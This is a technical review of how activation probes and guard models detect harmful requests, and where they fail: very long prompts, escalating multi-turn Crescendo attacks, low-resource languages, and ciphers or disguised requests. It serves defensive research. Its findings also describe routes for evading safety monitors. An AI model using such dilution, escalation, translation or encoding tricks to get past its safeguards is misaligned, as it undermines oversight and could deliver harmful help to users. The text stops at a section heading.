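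Code that comes after the request can't change the activations at the request, so it is unsurprising that probes still detect the harm when the request comes first. When the request comes last, its activations could depend on everything before it, so it was less obvious that they would still reveal the harm. The low overall miss rates suggest that they usually do, although the group doesn't report results by position.

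The rolling-attention probe keeps most of this benefit with far fewer false alarms. At the main threshold, it missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts. At the stricter threshold, it missed 9.96% and flagged 0.37%. Both of Flash's error rates fall between those at the two thresholds, so the probe and Flash are about equally good on long prompts. A probe designed by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, missed 4.76% and flagged 1.72%. AlphaEvolve's search scored candidate designs partly on long prompts, so this result only partly tests transfer from short prompts to long ones.

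The other fix is to keep softmax and train on long prompts. This cut the attention probe's misses to 1.34%, with false alarms at 1.17%. The formula for the gap suggests why it can work. In short prompts, a modest gap in attention scores already gives the harmful request nearly all the weight, so training on them creates little pressure to widen the gap. Training on long prompts creates more pressure, and the gap doesn't have to become enormous because the size needed grows only logarithmically with prompt length.

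Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A single prompt can produce activations for a million tokens, and a full training set doesn't fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so the group had to build software that moved data in and out of memory during training. A new aggregation rule avoids that expense, which matters to developers who want to try many probe designs.

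Long prompts defeat activation probes that use softmax or plain averaging and were trained only on short prompts. Either changing the aggregation method or training on long prompts is enough to fix this.

### Why Flash-Lite failed and Flash did not

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55% of the long attacks. It was a prompted classifier with no detector training set, so a lack of long training examples in such a set can't explain the misses. It also doesn't flag too little in general. On short prompts it caught more attacks than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it flagged a quarter of the harmless security questions, more than either Flash or Pro.

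A more likely explanation is that Flash-Lite is bad at finding things in long texts. Google DeepMind's document on a newer model, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), includes older models' results on a test of retrieving a particular one of eight similar passages from a long text. At 128,000 tokens, 2.5 Flash scored 54.3% and 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 30.6%. At a million tokens, they scored 21.0% and 5.4%.

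Two models are not much evidence for a link between retrieval and detection. Flash's low retrieval score also shows the retrieval test is much harder than Google's detection task, on which Flash missed only 6%. If the link is real, newer cheap models should classify long prompts better. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) reports that the model scored 21.3% on the retrieval test at a million tokens, about the same as the older Flash.

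Language models may lose a short request in a long text for the same reason that attention probes do, since they also use softmax to decide how much each token draws on the others. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. The head gave nearly all its weight to the right item in sets of that size, but as the sets grew, the weights spread out until they were almost equal.

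They also proved that, in a standard language model, this must happen to every softmax attention head that draws on the whole text once the text is long enough. If the highest and lowest attention scores differ by δ, no single token out of n can get more than e^δ/n of the weight. The largest gap they measured in Gemma 7B was 32.7. At that gap, the limit would have no practical effect even at a million tokens, so the proof doesn't explain by itself why Flash-Lite failed at this length while Flash did not.

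*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures in document collections of around a million tokens to the spreading of softmax weights. One remedy it examines multiplies the attention scores by the logarithm of the number of items, so that the gap between scores grows fast enough to keep up with the length of the text. In the invented example, going from 200 tokens to 900,000 would widen the gap from 5.7 to about 14.7, and the harmful request would keep 99.6% of the weight.

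Smaller prompted models start missing harmful content at far shorter lengths. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters numbered lists of sentences and asked which were harmful. The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the lists grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and they did worse when harmful sentences were rare. Llama 3 missed more partly because it flagged fewer sentences overall, not only because it became less able to recognize harmful ones. When it judged sentences one at a time, it called 71% of a hate-speech dataset hateful, although the true share was 38%. When it judged a whole list, its estimate of how many were harmful was closer to the truth.

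### The same failure in trained guard models

Several organisations publish guard models, which are text classifiers trained to screen prompts and responses. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 of them, counting the strict and loose settings of two models separately. They placed short texts from 17 safety benchmarks inside harmless Wikipedia passages and varied the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words.

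Over that range, the average miss rate rose by 50 percentage points, while the average false-alarm rate rose by only about one. Meta's Llama Guard 3 went from missing 34% of harmful texts to missing 86%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard degraded the least, going from 16% to 31%. It reasons before it answers, but that can't fully explain its smaller increase, because the miss rates of two other guard models that reason rose by 44 and 63 points.

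Unlike Google's test of inputs, the experiment also covers exchange classifiers. The guard models missed about 17% of cases when a harmful response made up at least half of the text, and 66% when it made up less than 0.5%. The pattern for harmful prompts was similar.

To separate dilution from length, Chen and colleagues made a second set of long texts by repeating the harmful passage from start to end. The models' miss rate rose by 18 points on these texts, compared with 51 when Wikipedia text filled the space. Dilution therefore seems to matter more than length. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because a classifier that handles long texts badly could still catch one of the many copies.

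In six of the models, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five as the text grew. Chen and colleagues then multiplied that attention by eight in the few attention heads that focused most on harmful passages. This cut the miss rate by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Diluted attention therefore causes some of the misses, but this intervention recovered only a small part of the loss. Hiding everything except the harmful passage cut the miss rate by 22 points.

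A simpler fix needs no access to the model's internals. Chen and colleagues split each text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, ran the guard model on each one, and flagged the whole text if the model flagged any chunk. On 32,000-word texts, chunking raised the six models' average F1 score, which is lowered by both missed harmful texts and false alarms, from 40 to 79 out of 100. That is close to the 83 they scored on the shortest texts without chunking. The models received no new training, so they could already recognise in short texts much of what they missed in long ones. This method takes a hard maximum over chunks, and it repairs a guard model in much the same way that a new aggregation rule repairs a probe.

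Chunking also has the drawbacks of a hard maximum. Every extra chunk is another chance of a false alarm, and the classifier may miss harm that is clear only across several chunks. *AprielGuard* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, gives a possible example of the false alarms. It tested Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that can read only 512 tokens at a time, on overlapping chunks. The classifier wrongly flagged 17% of harmless texts in public benchmarks of attacks, and 71% of the harmless records in a set from AI agents at work, where some records were 32,000 tokens long. Chunking may not be the main cause, because two other guard models that ServiceNow ran without it flagged 62% and 90% of the harmless records.

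ServiceNow trained its guard model, AprielGuard, on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. On the agent records, AprielGuard caught 77% of the unsafe cases with a false-alarm rate of 2%, while Llama Guard 3 caught 23% with a rate of 5%. This suggests that training on long texts may help text classifiers as well as probes. But ServiceNow also trained AprielGuard on agent records and built the test itself, so the model's advantage may come from training on that format rather than on long texts.

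## Which detector misses more when harm builds up over several turns?

A multi-turn attack may contain no single harmful request for a detector to find, whereas a very long prompt may contain a tiny one that a detector can still find. A user might ask how a famous computer worm spread, then which of its tricks would still work today, and then type "write that up as a script". Each message looks innocent by itself, and the last is dangerous only because of what "that" refers to. Crescendo, an attack method that several studies use, automates this with a language model that starts with harmless questions, moves towards its goal in small steps, and backs up whenever the target model refuses.

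The label "harmful" therefore applies to the whole conversation. A detector that scores messages one at a time can classify every message correctly and still miss the attack. A detector that takes the whole history as input avoids this problem, but it has to distinguish an escalating conversation from a legitimate one about the same subject.

### Google's escalating conversations

Kramár and colleagues tested their detectors on synthetic conversations that begin with harmless or ambiguous security questions and become openly malicious over several turns. They also made look-alikes, which develop similarly but never turn malicious. The paper lists 320 multi-turn test cases, and its percentages are consistent with 259 attacks and 61 look-alikes.

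| Detector | Misses, multi-turn attacks | False alarms, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.51% | 19.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.85% | 13.11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.41% | 14.75% |
| Rolling-attention probe (the group's selected probe) | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Rolling-attention probe, switched to a hard maximum | 22.01% | 11.48% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 20.85% | 9.84% |
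| Attention probe, softmax | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Linear probe, mean | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 5.41% | 75.41% |

Flash and the selected probe did equally well on short attacks, but Flash missed 35 of the multi-turn attacks and the probe missed 68, a gap too large to be chance. Flash also flagged 12 of the 61 look-alikes, and the probe flagged 7. That difference of five could easily be chance, so it is hard to know how much of the probe's higher miss rate comes from weaker detection and how much from a stricter threshold.

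The probes are easier to compare with Pro, because some have almost the same error rates. The 20-head MultiMax probe missed 54 attacks, as many as Pro, and raised six false alarms to Pro's eight. The rolling-attention probe with a hard maximum missed 57 and raised seven. Choosing the best of a dozen probes after seeing the test results overstates their performance, and the 20-head probe is the one that flagged most harmless long prompts. Still, the better probes seem to separate these conversations about as well as Pro. None matched Flash on both error rates, although one came close, with 40 misses and 15 false alarms.

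The linear probes did much worse. The one that averages over all tokens missed 164 attacks, probably in part because the harmless early turns lower the average. Using the highest running average instead cut the misses to 14, but the probe then flagged 46 of the 61 look-alikes. The same change had worked much better on long prompts. A legitimate conversation about security probably contains some passage that scores high, so a rule based on the highest-scoring passage can't separate it from an attack.

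### How far is the gap one of training data?

The probes' training data contained 1,928 short attacks and only 41 multi-turn ones. The group also seems to have set the thresholds without any multi-turn conversations, although the paper lists 80 in its validation data. A shortage of multi-turn examples is therefore an obvious explanation for the probes' misses.

The shortage of training examples is probably not the whole explanation, because the prompted classifiers, which used no detector training data, got worse too. Compared with short attacks, the miss rate rose by about 5 percentage points for both Flash and Pro, 16 points for Flash-Lite, and 18 points for the selected probe. The multi-turn attacks may simply be harder to recognise, or some may be mislabelled. Flash-Lite's result also suggests that a weaker model's miss rate can rise nearly as much as that of a probe trained on few examples.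 To separate these explanations, the group would have to train the probes on several hundred more escalating conversations and test them again, but it reports no such experiment.

Research on smaller models gives some reason to think that more examples would help. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters under three automated attack methods, including Crescendo. They averaged the activations at the end of the user's message for harmful goals, then subtracted the average for harmless goals on matching topics. This gives a direction in activation space, and measuring how far a new conversation lies along it amounts to a simple linear probe.

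Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate in later turns. Separation was best when the model had the full history, and it generally fell when the researchers removed the earlier turns or combined the conversation into one message. Directions computed from the last turns of real attacks also worked better than directions computed from single prompts. So the activations contain information about the accumulated harm, but a probe trained on single prompts may use the wrong direction to detect it. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that later turns may just state the harmful aim more openly, which would also help a text classifier.

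More multi-turn data might not be enough if it all comes from one kind of attack. Directions computed from one attack method generally worked less well on the others. The weakest transfer involved X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan an attack before carrying it out.

An earlier experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model to disrupt its own activations when a request is harmful. Earlier work had found that circuit breakers cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran 20 automated multi-turn Crescendo attacks for each of ten harmful goals, and 54.2% succeeded. In the five successful attacks they examined closely, the model's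 activations during its final reply had moved towards the region identified as harmless from single-turn examples.

The two findings are compatible because a conversation can fall on the harmless side of one boundary and the harmful side of another. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared activations during the reply with a boundary learned from single prompts, whereas Husieva and Alvarez measured activations at the end of the user's message and got their best directions from multi-turn attacks. If the difference in training data explains the results, the failure is largely due to a gap in that data, at least for these small models.

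### Scoring a reply before it turns harmful

A related problem arises within a single reply. Anthropic's probe scores each reply as Claude writes it, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges open with the same explanation of laboratory ventilation, and one then moves on to making a nerve agent. Ordinary training labels every token of the nerve-agent exchange harmful and every token of the other harmless. The shared opening gets both labels, so training error there is lowest when the probe assigns it a 0.5 probability of being harmful, even though it is harmless.

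Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. They average the raw scores z over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

This keeps one stray token from dominating. They then weight the error at each position by a softmax of the smoothed scores:

wₜ = e^z̄ₜ / (sum of e^z̄ over all positions)

loss = sum of wₜ × Lₜ over all positions

Lₜ is the binary cross-entropy loss at position t. It equals −ln p for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p is the sigmoid of z̄ₜ. The sums start at the sixteenth token, where the first full window ends.

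In an invented exchange with three positions, the first two are in the harmless opening and have smoothed scores of −4, and the third is in the harmful part and scores 4. The developers want these scores, but because the whole exchange is labelled "harmful", the error is about 4.02 at each of the first two positions and 0.02 at the third. A plain average gives a loss of 2.68, so training would push the opening's scores up. The softmax gives the third position 99.9% of the weight, which lowers the loss to 0.02, so scoring the opening as harmless adds very little to the loss.

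The weighting also penalizes false alarms more heavily. For a harmless exchange with the same three scores, the plain average would be 1.35 and the weighted loss 4.02. The heavier penalty suits a detector that runs during the reply, because a single high score is enough to stop everything that follows.

Either change alone reduced the number of attacks that the probes missed, and the two together worked best. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse, as did two alternatives that train on the highest score so far. One difficulty with such methods is that each training step uses only the token with that score. In use, the probe replaces the 16-token window with a running average, so the software stores only one number.

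A Crescendo attack also opens with harmless turns in a conversation labelled harmful, so the same training should help there. Cunningham and colleagues don't break down their results by number of turns, so the size of any benefit is unknown. Kramár and colleagues avoided the problem of harmless openings by scoring only complete inputs.

### Tests on the same conversations

Three studies from 2026 tested both guard models and a detector based on a model's internals against the same multi-turn attacks. The internal detector did much better in two of them, but neither comparison is fair to the guard models.

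Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, built a monitor that reads the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, before each reply. It estimates the risk at each turn and adds up the evidence:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ)

Λ is the turn's risk in log-odds, the same scale as a linear probe's raw score z, and κ is the average Λ in harmless conversations. The monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a limit. Suppose κ is −3, the limit is 4, and three turns have log-odds of −2, −1.5 and −1. G rises to 1, then 2.5, then 4.5, which triggers an alarm even though no turn had a risk above 27%. When G is near the limit, the monitor also predicts how the conversation might continue, to warn earlier.

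On the largest of three benchmarks, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.91, while five guard models scored between 0.65 and 0.82. The monitor raised false alarms on 7.9% of harmless conversations, compared with 15% to 22% for the guard models. On average, its alarm came 1.1 turns before the model first gave a harmful reply, whereas the guard models' alarms came slightly after that reply. Results on the other two benchmarks were similar.

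However, the guard models classified each turn separately, while the monitor's activations depended on the whole conversation so far. Yan and colleagues also trained the monitor on other conversations from the same benchmarks. The component that links one turn to the next explains only part of the monitor's lead. When they removed it, the miss rate rose from 11% to 17% and the false-alarm rate rose to 9.8%, which was still below every guard model's. A fairer test would give the guard models the full conversation and train them on the same examples.

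Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, studied attempts to talk an AI agent into revealing private information. Their linear probe reads the change in activations from each turn to the next and adds up the scores. With aₜ for the activations after turn t and w for the probe's weights, the intermediate terms cancel:

(a₁ − a₀)·w + (a₂ − a₁)·w + … + (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)·w = (aₜ − a₀)·w

The total depends only on the starting and current activations. Once trained, the method is therefore equivalent to an ordinary linear probe on the full history with the starting activations subtracted, although training on the changes may produce different weights.

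In a test based on an insurance company, no attack got past the probe, while 65% got past Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard also flagged every harmless conversation, a higher rate than for attacks. That suggests it was badly suited to the task, even with the privacy rules in its instructions, so its results are weak evidence about text classifiers in general. Das and Fioretto had trained the probe on the same kind of conversation. They report that its false-alarm rate was 0.05%, which would take nearly 2,000 harmless test cases to measure. The test set seems to have been far smaller, so the figure may be a typo for 5%.

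The third study, *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta and Masoudi, 2026), found that both kinds of detector failed. It tested GradSafe and Llama Guard 3 on the user's messages without the model's replies. GradSafe computes how the model's weights would have to change to make a compliant answer more likely and compares that change with the pattern for known harmful prompts, so it is not an activation probe.

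On 537 attacks written by people, GradSafe's AUROC was 0.81 when it scored each message separately and 0.74 when it scored all the messages together. Llama Guard's was about 0.45. On 149 successful Crescendo attacks, GradSafe's AUROC fell to 0.50 on single messages and 0.31 on groups of three, and Llama Guard's was between 0.14 and 0.19. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector usually rated the attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. Crescendo's messages are polite and neutrally worded, while some of the real conversations used for comparison contained role-play and even jailbreak templates.

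Sheta and Masoudi also found that the choice of harmless conversations can determine the result. When GradSafe scored three messages at a time, it separated the human-written attacks from synthetic chats about subjects such as cooking and travel with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC was only 0.76 when the harmless conversations were real. A threshold that flagged 9% of the synthetic chats flagged 91% of the real ones. Google's look-alikes and the harmless conversations in the *SafeDream* tests were also synthetic. They are a harder test than chats about cooking because their topics are much closer to those of the attacks, but their false-alarm rates may still be a poor guide to real traffic.

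The harmful material in a Crescendo attack usually appears in the model's reply, which neither GradSafe nor Llama Guard received. An exchange classifier or a probe that runs during the reply would have access to it, but none of these studies compares the two on Crescendo attacks.

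## How do the two detectors hold up on text that is not in English?

Neither Kramár and colleagues at Google nor Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic report error rates by language, so most of the evidence comes from smaller open models and prompts translated from English.

Models refuse harmful requests less often in some languages than in others, which leaves more for detectors to catch in those languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with more than 1% of the archive, such as English and Japanese, and 43.9% in languages with less than 0.1%, such as Swahili and Amharic, which researchers call low-resource languages.

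### Why a probe might transfer

Sentences with the same meaning tend to produce similar activations in a language model, even if they are in different languages. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, measured this in Llama 3.3 70B across 53 languages. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated:

U = average similarity between translations − average similarity between unrelated sentences

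U was highest at layer 57 of 81, probably because the first layers still reflect the particular words, while the last ones prepare the next token in a particular language. On four tests of toxic language, a classifier using layer 57 averaged 73% accuracy, compared with 64% for layer 10 and 59% for the last layer.

If harmfulness also has a shared direction, a probe trained on English could work in Thai without any Thai examples. Aziz and colleagues computed one such direction from ten high-resource languages. It separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, including some in which the models answered most of the harmful prompts. Removing the direction from the activations also made the models stop refusing most harmful requests in the high-resource languages, so the direction affects the models' behavior and isn't merely a by-product of the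 test data.

### Where the transfer breaks down

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a low miss rate, because the threshold may be wrong for the new language. Suppose a probe scores harmful English prompts between 1 and 5 and harmless ones between −5 and −1, and the threshold is 0. If every score is 3 points lower in Amharic, harmful prompts score between −2 and 2 and harmless ones between −8 and −4. The AUROC is still 1, but the probe misses every harmful prompt that scores below 0. A threshold of −3 would catch them all.

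Aziz and colleagues found a downward shift of this kind in low-resource languages. Resetting the threshold with one or two harmful and harmless examples in the new language often improved the F1 score. For Gemma, examples from one low-resource language worked almost as well for the others. For Llama, the average F1 score was 0.80 on the language that supplied the examples but 0.63 on the rest, so a company might need examples in each language.

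A new threshold can't help if the scores no longer separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that earlier tests made the task too easy by using harmless prompts that look nothing like the harmful ones. They trained linear probes on English prompts only and tested them in nine other languages. The easy test paired harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The hard one used XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to kill a computer process, and 200 harmful counterparts. (The paper also describes the 200 as safe, apparently by mistake, since it labels them harmful.)

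The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, two open models, in eight of the ten languages.

| Language | Qwen, easy test | Qwen, hard test | Aya, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
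| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

On the hard test in Amharic, the probes were barely better than guessing. Some of the loss may come from the machine translation. English uses "kill" for both people and processes, but another language may not, so a translator that picks the wrong verb can change the prompt's meaning. Balani and Panda checked translation quality by translating the prompts back into English, which could restore "kill" and hide the mistake. Still, the AUROC for Qwen fell by 0.21 in Telugu but only 0.02 in Vietnamese, although the two languages scored about the same on that check.

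Another possible cause is that the models split some languages into many more tokens. Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word and about one in Mandarin. But Hindi takes as many tokens as Amharic, and accuracy fell far less in Hindi. The probes were trained only on 450 English prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on Amharic prompts would help.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached an even more pessimistic result for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with translations that native speakers had corrected. Let e be the average activations for harmful English prompts minus the average for harmless ones, and let t be the same difference in another language. They computed:

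share retained = (t · e) / (e · e)

Along the English direction, harmful English prompts score higher on average than harmless ones. In other languages, this gap was less than 10% of its English size for nearly every combination of model and language. It was often slightly negative, meaning that harmless prompts scored slightly higher on average. The exception was Swahili in Llama, where the gap was 27% of its English size.

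This is hard to reconcile with the transfer that Aziz and colleagues found, since both groups tested Qwen2.5 and Llama on Swahili and Amharic. Aziz and colleagues derived their direction from ten languages, which may have removed features specific to English, while Oppong and colleagues used only English. The groups also used different prompts, and Balani and Panda's results show how much the choice of prompt can matter.

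The best layer to probe may also differ by language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that alignment between languages shifted across layers in one Qwen model tested on Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. If other models behave the same way, a probe that reads a single layer, like Google's, would be more vulnerable to a change of language than one that reads every layer, like Anthropic's.

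### A probe against guard models

Verma and colleagues ran the broadest direct comparison. Their detector, OmniGuard, is a small neural network that takes the average activations at layer 57 of Llama 3.3 70B as input. They trained it on 2,800 English examples and their translations into 28 other languages and eight ciphers. The strongest detector they compared it with was PolyGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages.

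The table shows accuracy on seven English test sets that Verma and colleagues translated.

| Detector | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard (activations) | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% |
| AegisGuard, strict setting | 88.1% | 76.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2% | 75.8% |
| DuoGuard | 71.4% | 46.3% |
| WildGuard | 81.4% | 43.5% |

PolyGuard did better in high-resource languages and OmniGuard in low-resource ones. OmniGuard dropped less than 3 points from the first group to the second, while PolyGuard dropped 15. There are several problems with taking this as good evidence that activations hold up better than text.

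Accuracy here mostly measures how often a detector flags text. One of the weaker classifiers in the study scored almost zero on five of the seven sets and about 50% on the other two, as a detector that flags nothing would if the five sets contained only harmful prompts. On the two sets that seem to include harmless text, PolyGuard beat OmniGuard by one or two points, even though the averages include ciphers, which PolyGuard handles badly. It also did better on separate Thai and Ukrainian sets that include harmless text. Some of OmniGuard's lead could therefore come from a lower threshold for flagging text. But those four sets contain toxic messages rather than requests for dangerous help, so PolyGuard may instead be better at detecting toxic messages.

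OmniGuard also benefited from using a model ten times the size of PolyGuard. OmniGuard tended to be more accurate in languages where Llama was better at telling positive from negative sentiment. A guard model built on a 70-billion-parameter model might have held up better too.

To make the training more similar, Verma and colleagues fine-tuned PolyGuard on the languages they had used for OmniGuard, then tested both on languages that neither set of examples included. OmniGuard averaged 82% and PolyGuard 75%, a gap of 7 points. Before the fine-tuning, the gap across all the languages had been 19 points. The two gaps cover different languages, but the decrease suggests that much of OmniGuard's advantage came from its training data. A third of the "languages" in the test after fine-tuning were ciphers, so the gap in natural languages may be smaller than 7 points.

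### Is it the signal or the training data?

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* by changing only a text classifier's training data. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, to recognise jailbreaks in English and ten other languages, including Bengali, Burmese and Swahili. It caught 47% of the attacks when trained on English data and 97% when translations were added. In both cases, 97% of its alarms were correct.

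The effect is even larger when DeBERTa is trained with the group's own method. That model caught 10.6% of attacks after training on English and 97.3% after training on all the languages. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 330 attacks, 30 in each language. If so, the English-trained version caught 35 attacks, only five more than the number in English.

A classifier can sometimes catch attacks in a language it wasn't trained on. When Jiang and colleagues left one language at a time out of the training data and tested on it, the classifier still caught between 83% and 100% of the attacks, with the lowest rate in Burmese. These tests are small, however. Jailbreaks also often follow standard templates, and a classifier may recognise a translated template even if it can process little of the language, so harmful requests in plain words could be harder to catch.

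The same experiment included JBShield, a detector that checks a model's activations for signs of both toxicity and jailbreaking. Its F1 score was 0.51, below the 0.68 of PromptGuard, a text classifier trained on attacks in several languages. GPT-5, used as a prompted classifier, scored 0.96. So a detector that reads activations can do much worse across languages than a text classifier, even one that was not trained for the task.

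Fine-tuning on the translations didn't help every model. It left Qwen2.5's detection rate at 35%, but raised the newer Qwen3's from 36% to 94%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 had learned too little of these languages before fine-tuning. That probably isn't the full explanation, because the much smaller DeBERTa improved greatly after training on the same data.

*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes another comparison, by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. The detectors detect personal data, such as names and addresses, in English and Japanese messages to an AI agent from the Japanese company Rakuten. To protect privacy, Goodfire trained the probes and a DeBERTa text classifier on synthetic messages, then tested them on real ones. The probes use activations from Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the agent's main model, so they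 don't monitor the model that answers the user.

The best probes used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a longer list of numbers, which are mostly zero and often correspond to recognisable concepts. These probes lost much less accuracy on real messages than probes on the raw activations. But DeBERTa found as many items as they did when a match had to be exact, and more when covering half of an item was enough. Asking Llama to find the personal data gave an F1 score of 51%, compared with 96% for the best probe on the same model. Llama's lack of training for the task explains that gap better than the idea that activations contain something the text doesn't, because DeBERTa, a smaller text model, did at least as well as the probes after training.

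Goodfire's results on real messages combine English and Japanese, so they don't measure how well either detector works on real Japanese messages. The results for each language separately come from artificial messages and compare only the probes. The autoencoder helped in Japanese and in the mixed data, but not in English. The comparison between languages is imperfect because the Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a different autoencoder.

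An English-only text classifier is also a poor benchmark because newer guard models cover many languages. *Bielik Guard* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages, and *CREST* (2025) describes a guard model for more than 100 languages trained on data from only 13. On about 29,000 exchanges in 17 languages, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports average F1 scores of 0.86 for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 4 billion. Its developers designed the training data to stop the model from treating a non-Latin script as a sign of danger. Languages absent from training can still be harder. For user messages in six such Indian languages, *IndicGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores from 0.75 in Konkani to 0.84 in Nepali.

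On this evidence, gaps in training data explain much of the guard models' drop in performance in other languages. The studies don't establish that detectors work better on activations than on text when both have suitable training and use comparable models.

### Languages in which both may fail

The remaining errors may well overlap. Both detectors depend on a model that understands the language, and both usually learn from mostly English data, so their miss rates may rise together in low-resource languages. OmniGuard and PolyGuard both did worse in those languages, though by very different amounts. None of these comparisons includes the number of prompts that both detectors missed, so the overlap within any one language is unknown.

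The strongest evidence that probes can fail outside English comes from Amharic, where they scored near chance on look-alike prompts. The models' refusals add little protection there, since Qwen2.5 refused only 4.4% of the harmful Amharic requests in Aziz and colleagues' test. No study here tested a text classifier on the same look-alike prompts in Amharic, so it is unclear whether those prompts defeat both detectors.

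A model's poor understanding of a language sometimes also limits the harm it can do. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B reproduced English song lyrics on request but couldn't reproduce Yoruba ones because it doesn't write the language fluently. But on other harmful requests, it gave 35 unsafe replies to 375 prompts in five languages, including Yoruba and Swahili, and none to 75 prompts in English.

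A small version of Llama Guard 3 labelled those replies, and such labels are less reliable outside the major languages. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o agreed on 90% to 97% of replies in English, Chinese, Italian and Thai. In six other languages, including Swahili and Bengali, they agreed on an average of 72%. If researchers test one text classifier against labels from another, errors that the two share will count as correct answers.

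## What happens when harmful text is encoded or disguised?

Attackers may write in cipher specifically to get past a detector, whereas people write in Swahili or Thai for ordinary reasons. Ciphers and look-alike characters change how the text is written. Attackers can also disguise a request in plain text by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, swapping dangerous words for innocent ones, adding a standard jailbreak, or turning it into a story. A disguise works only if the model still understands the request and the detector doesn't recognise it.

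### Why a probe might see through a disguise

Suppose a user sends a harmful request in cipher and the model replies in the same cipher. An output-only classifier can recognise the harm only if it can decode the cipher, which it may be unable to do because classifiers are usually smaller than the models they protect. The model must represent the meaning of the request to answer it, so a probe on its activations could detect the harm without decoding the cipher itself.

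| | The text classifier can decode it | The text classifier can't decode it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model can decode it** | Both detectors may catch the attack | Only the probe is likely to catch it |
| **The model can't decode it** | The classifier may catch it, but the model can't give a useful answer anyway | Neither is likely to catch it, but the model can't give a useful answer |

The probe has an advantage only when the model can decode the text and the classifier can't. This happens in practice. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Fairoze and colleagues, who got past prompt classifiers in commercial use with encodings the classifiers couldn't decode.

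Disguises make the answers an attacker gets less accurate, because the model has to handle the disguise as well as the question. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. This difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

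A model that can decode a request may not do so right away. Cunningham and colleagues found that when attackers scattered a request across a long text, the attack often became detectable only once the model began its reply and put the pieces together. A probe that reads only the prompt, like Google's, might miss an attack that a probe on the reply would catch.

The model may also represent decoded text differently from plain text. A probe learns its weights from the activations in its training data. If encoded text produces different activations, the probe can miss a harmful request even though the model decodes it correctly.

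### Ciphers that the model has learned

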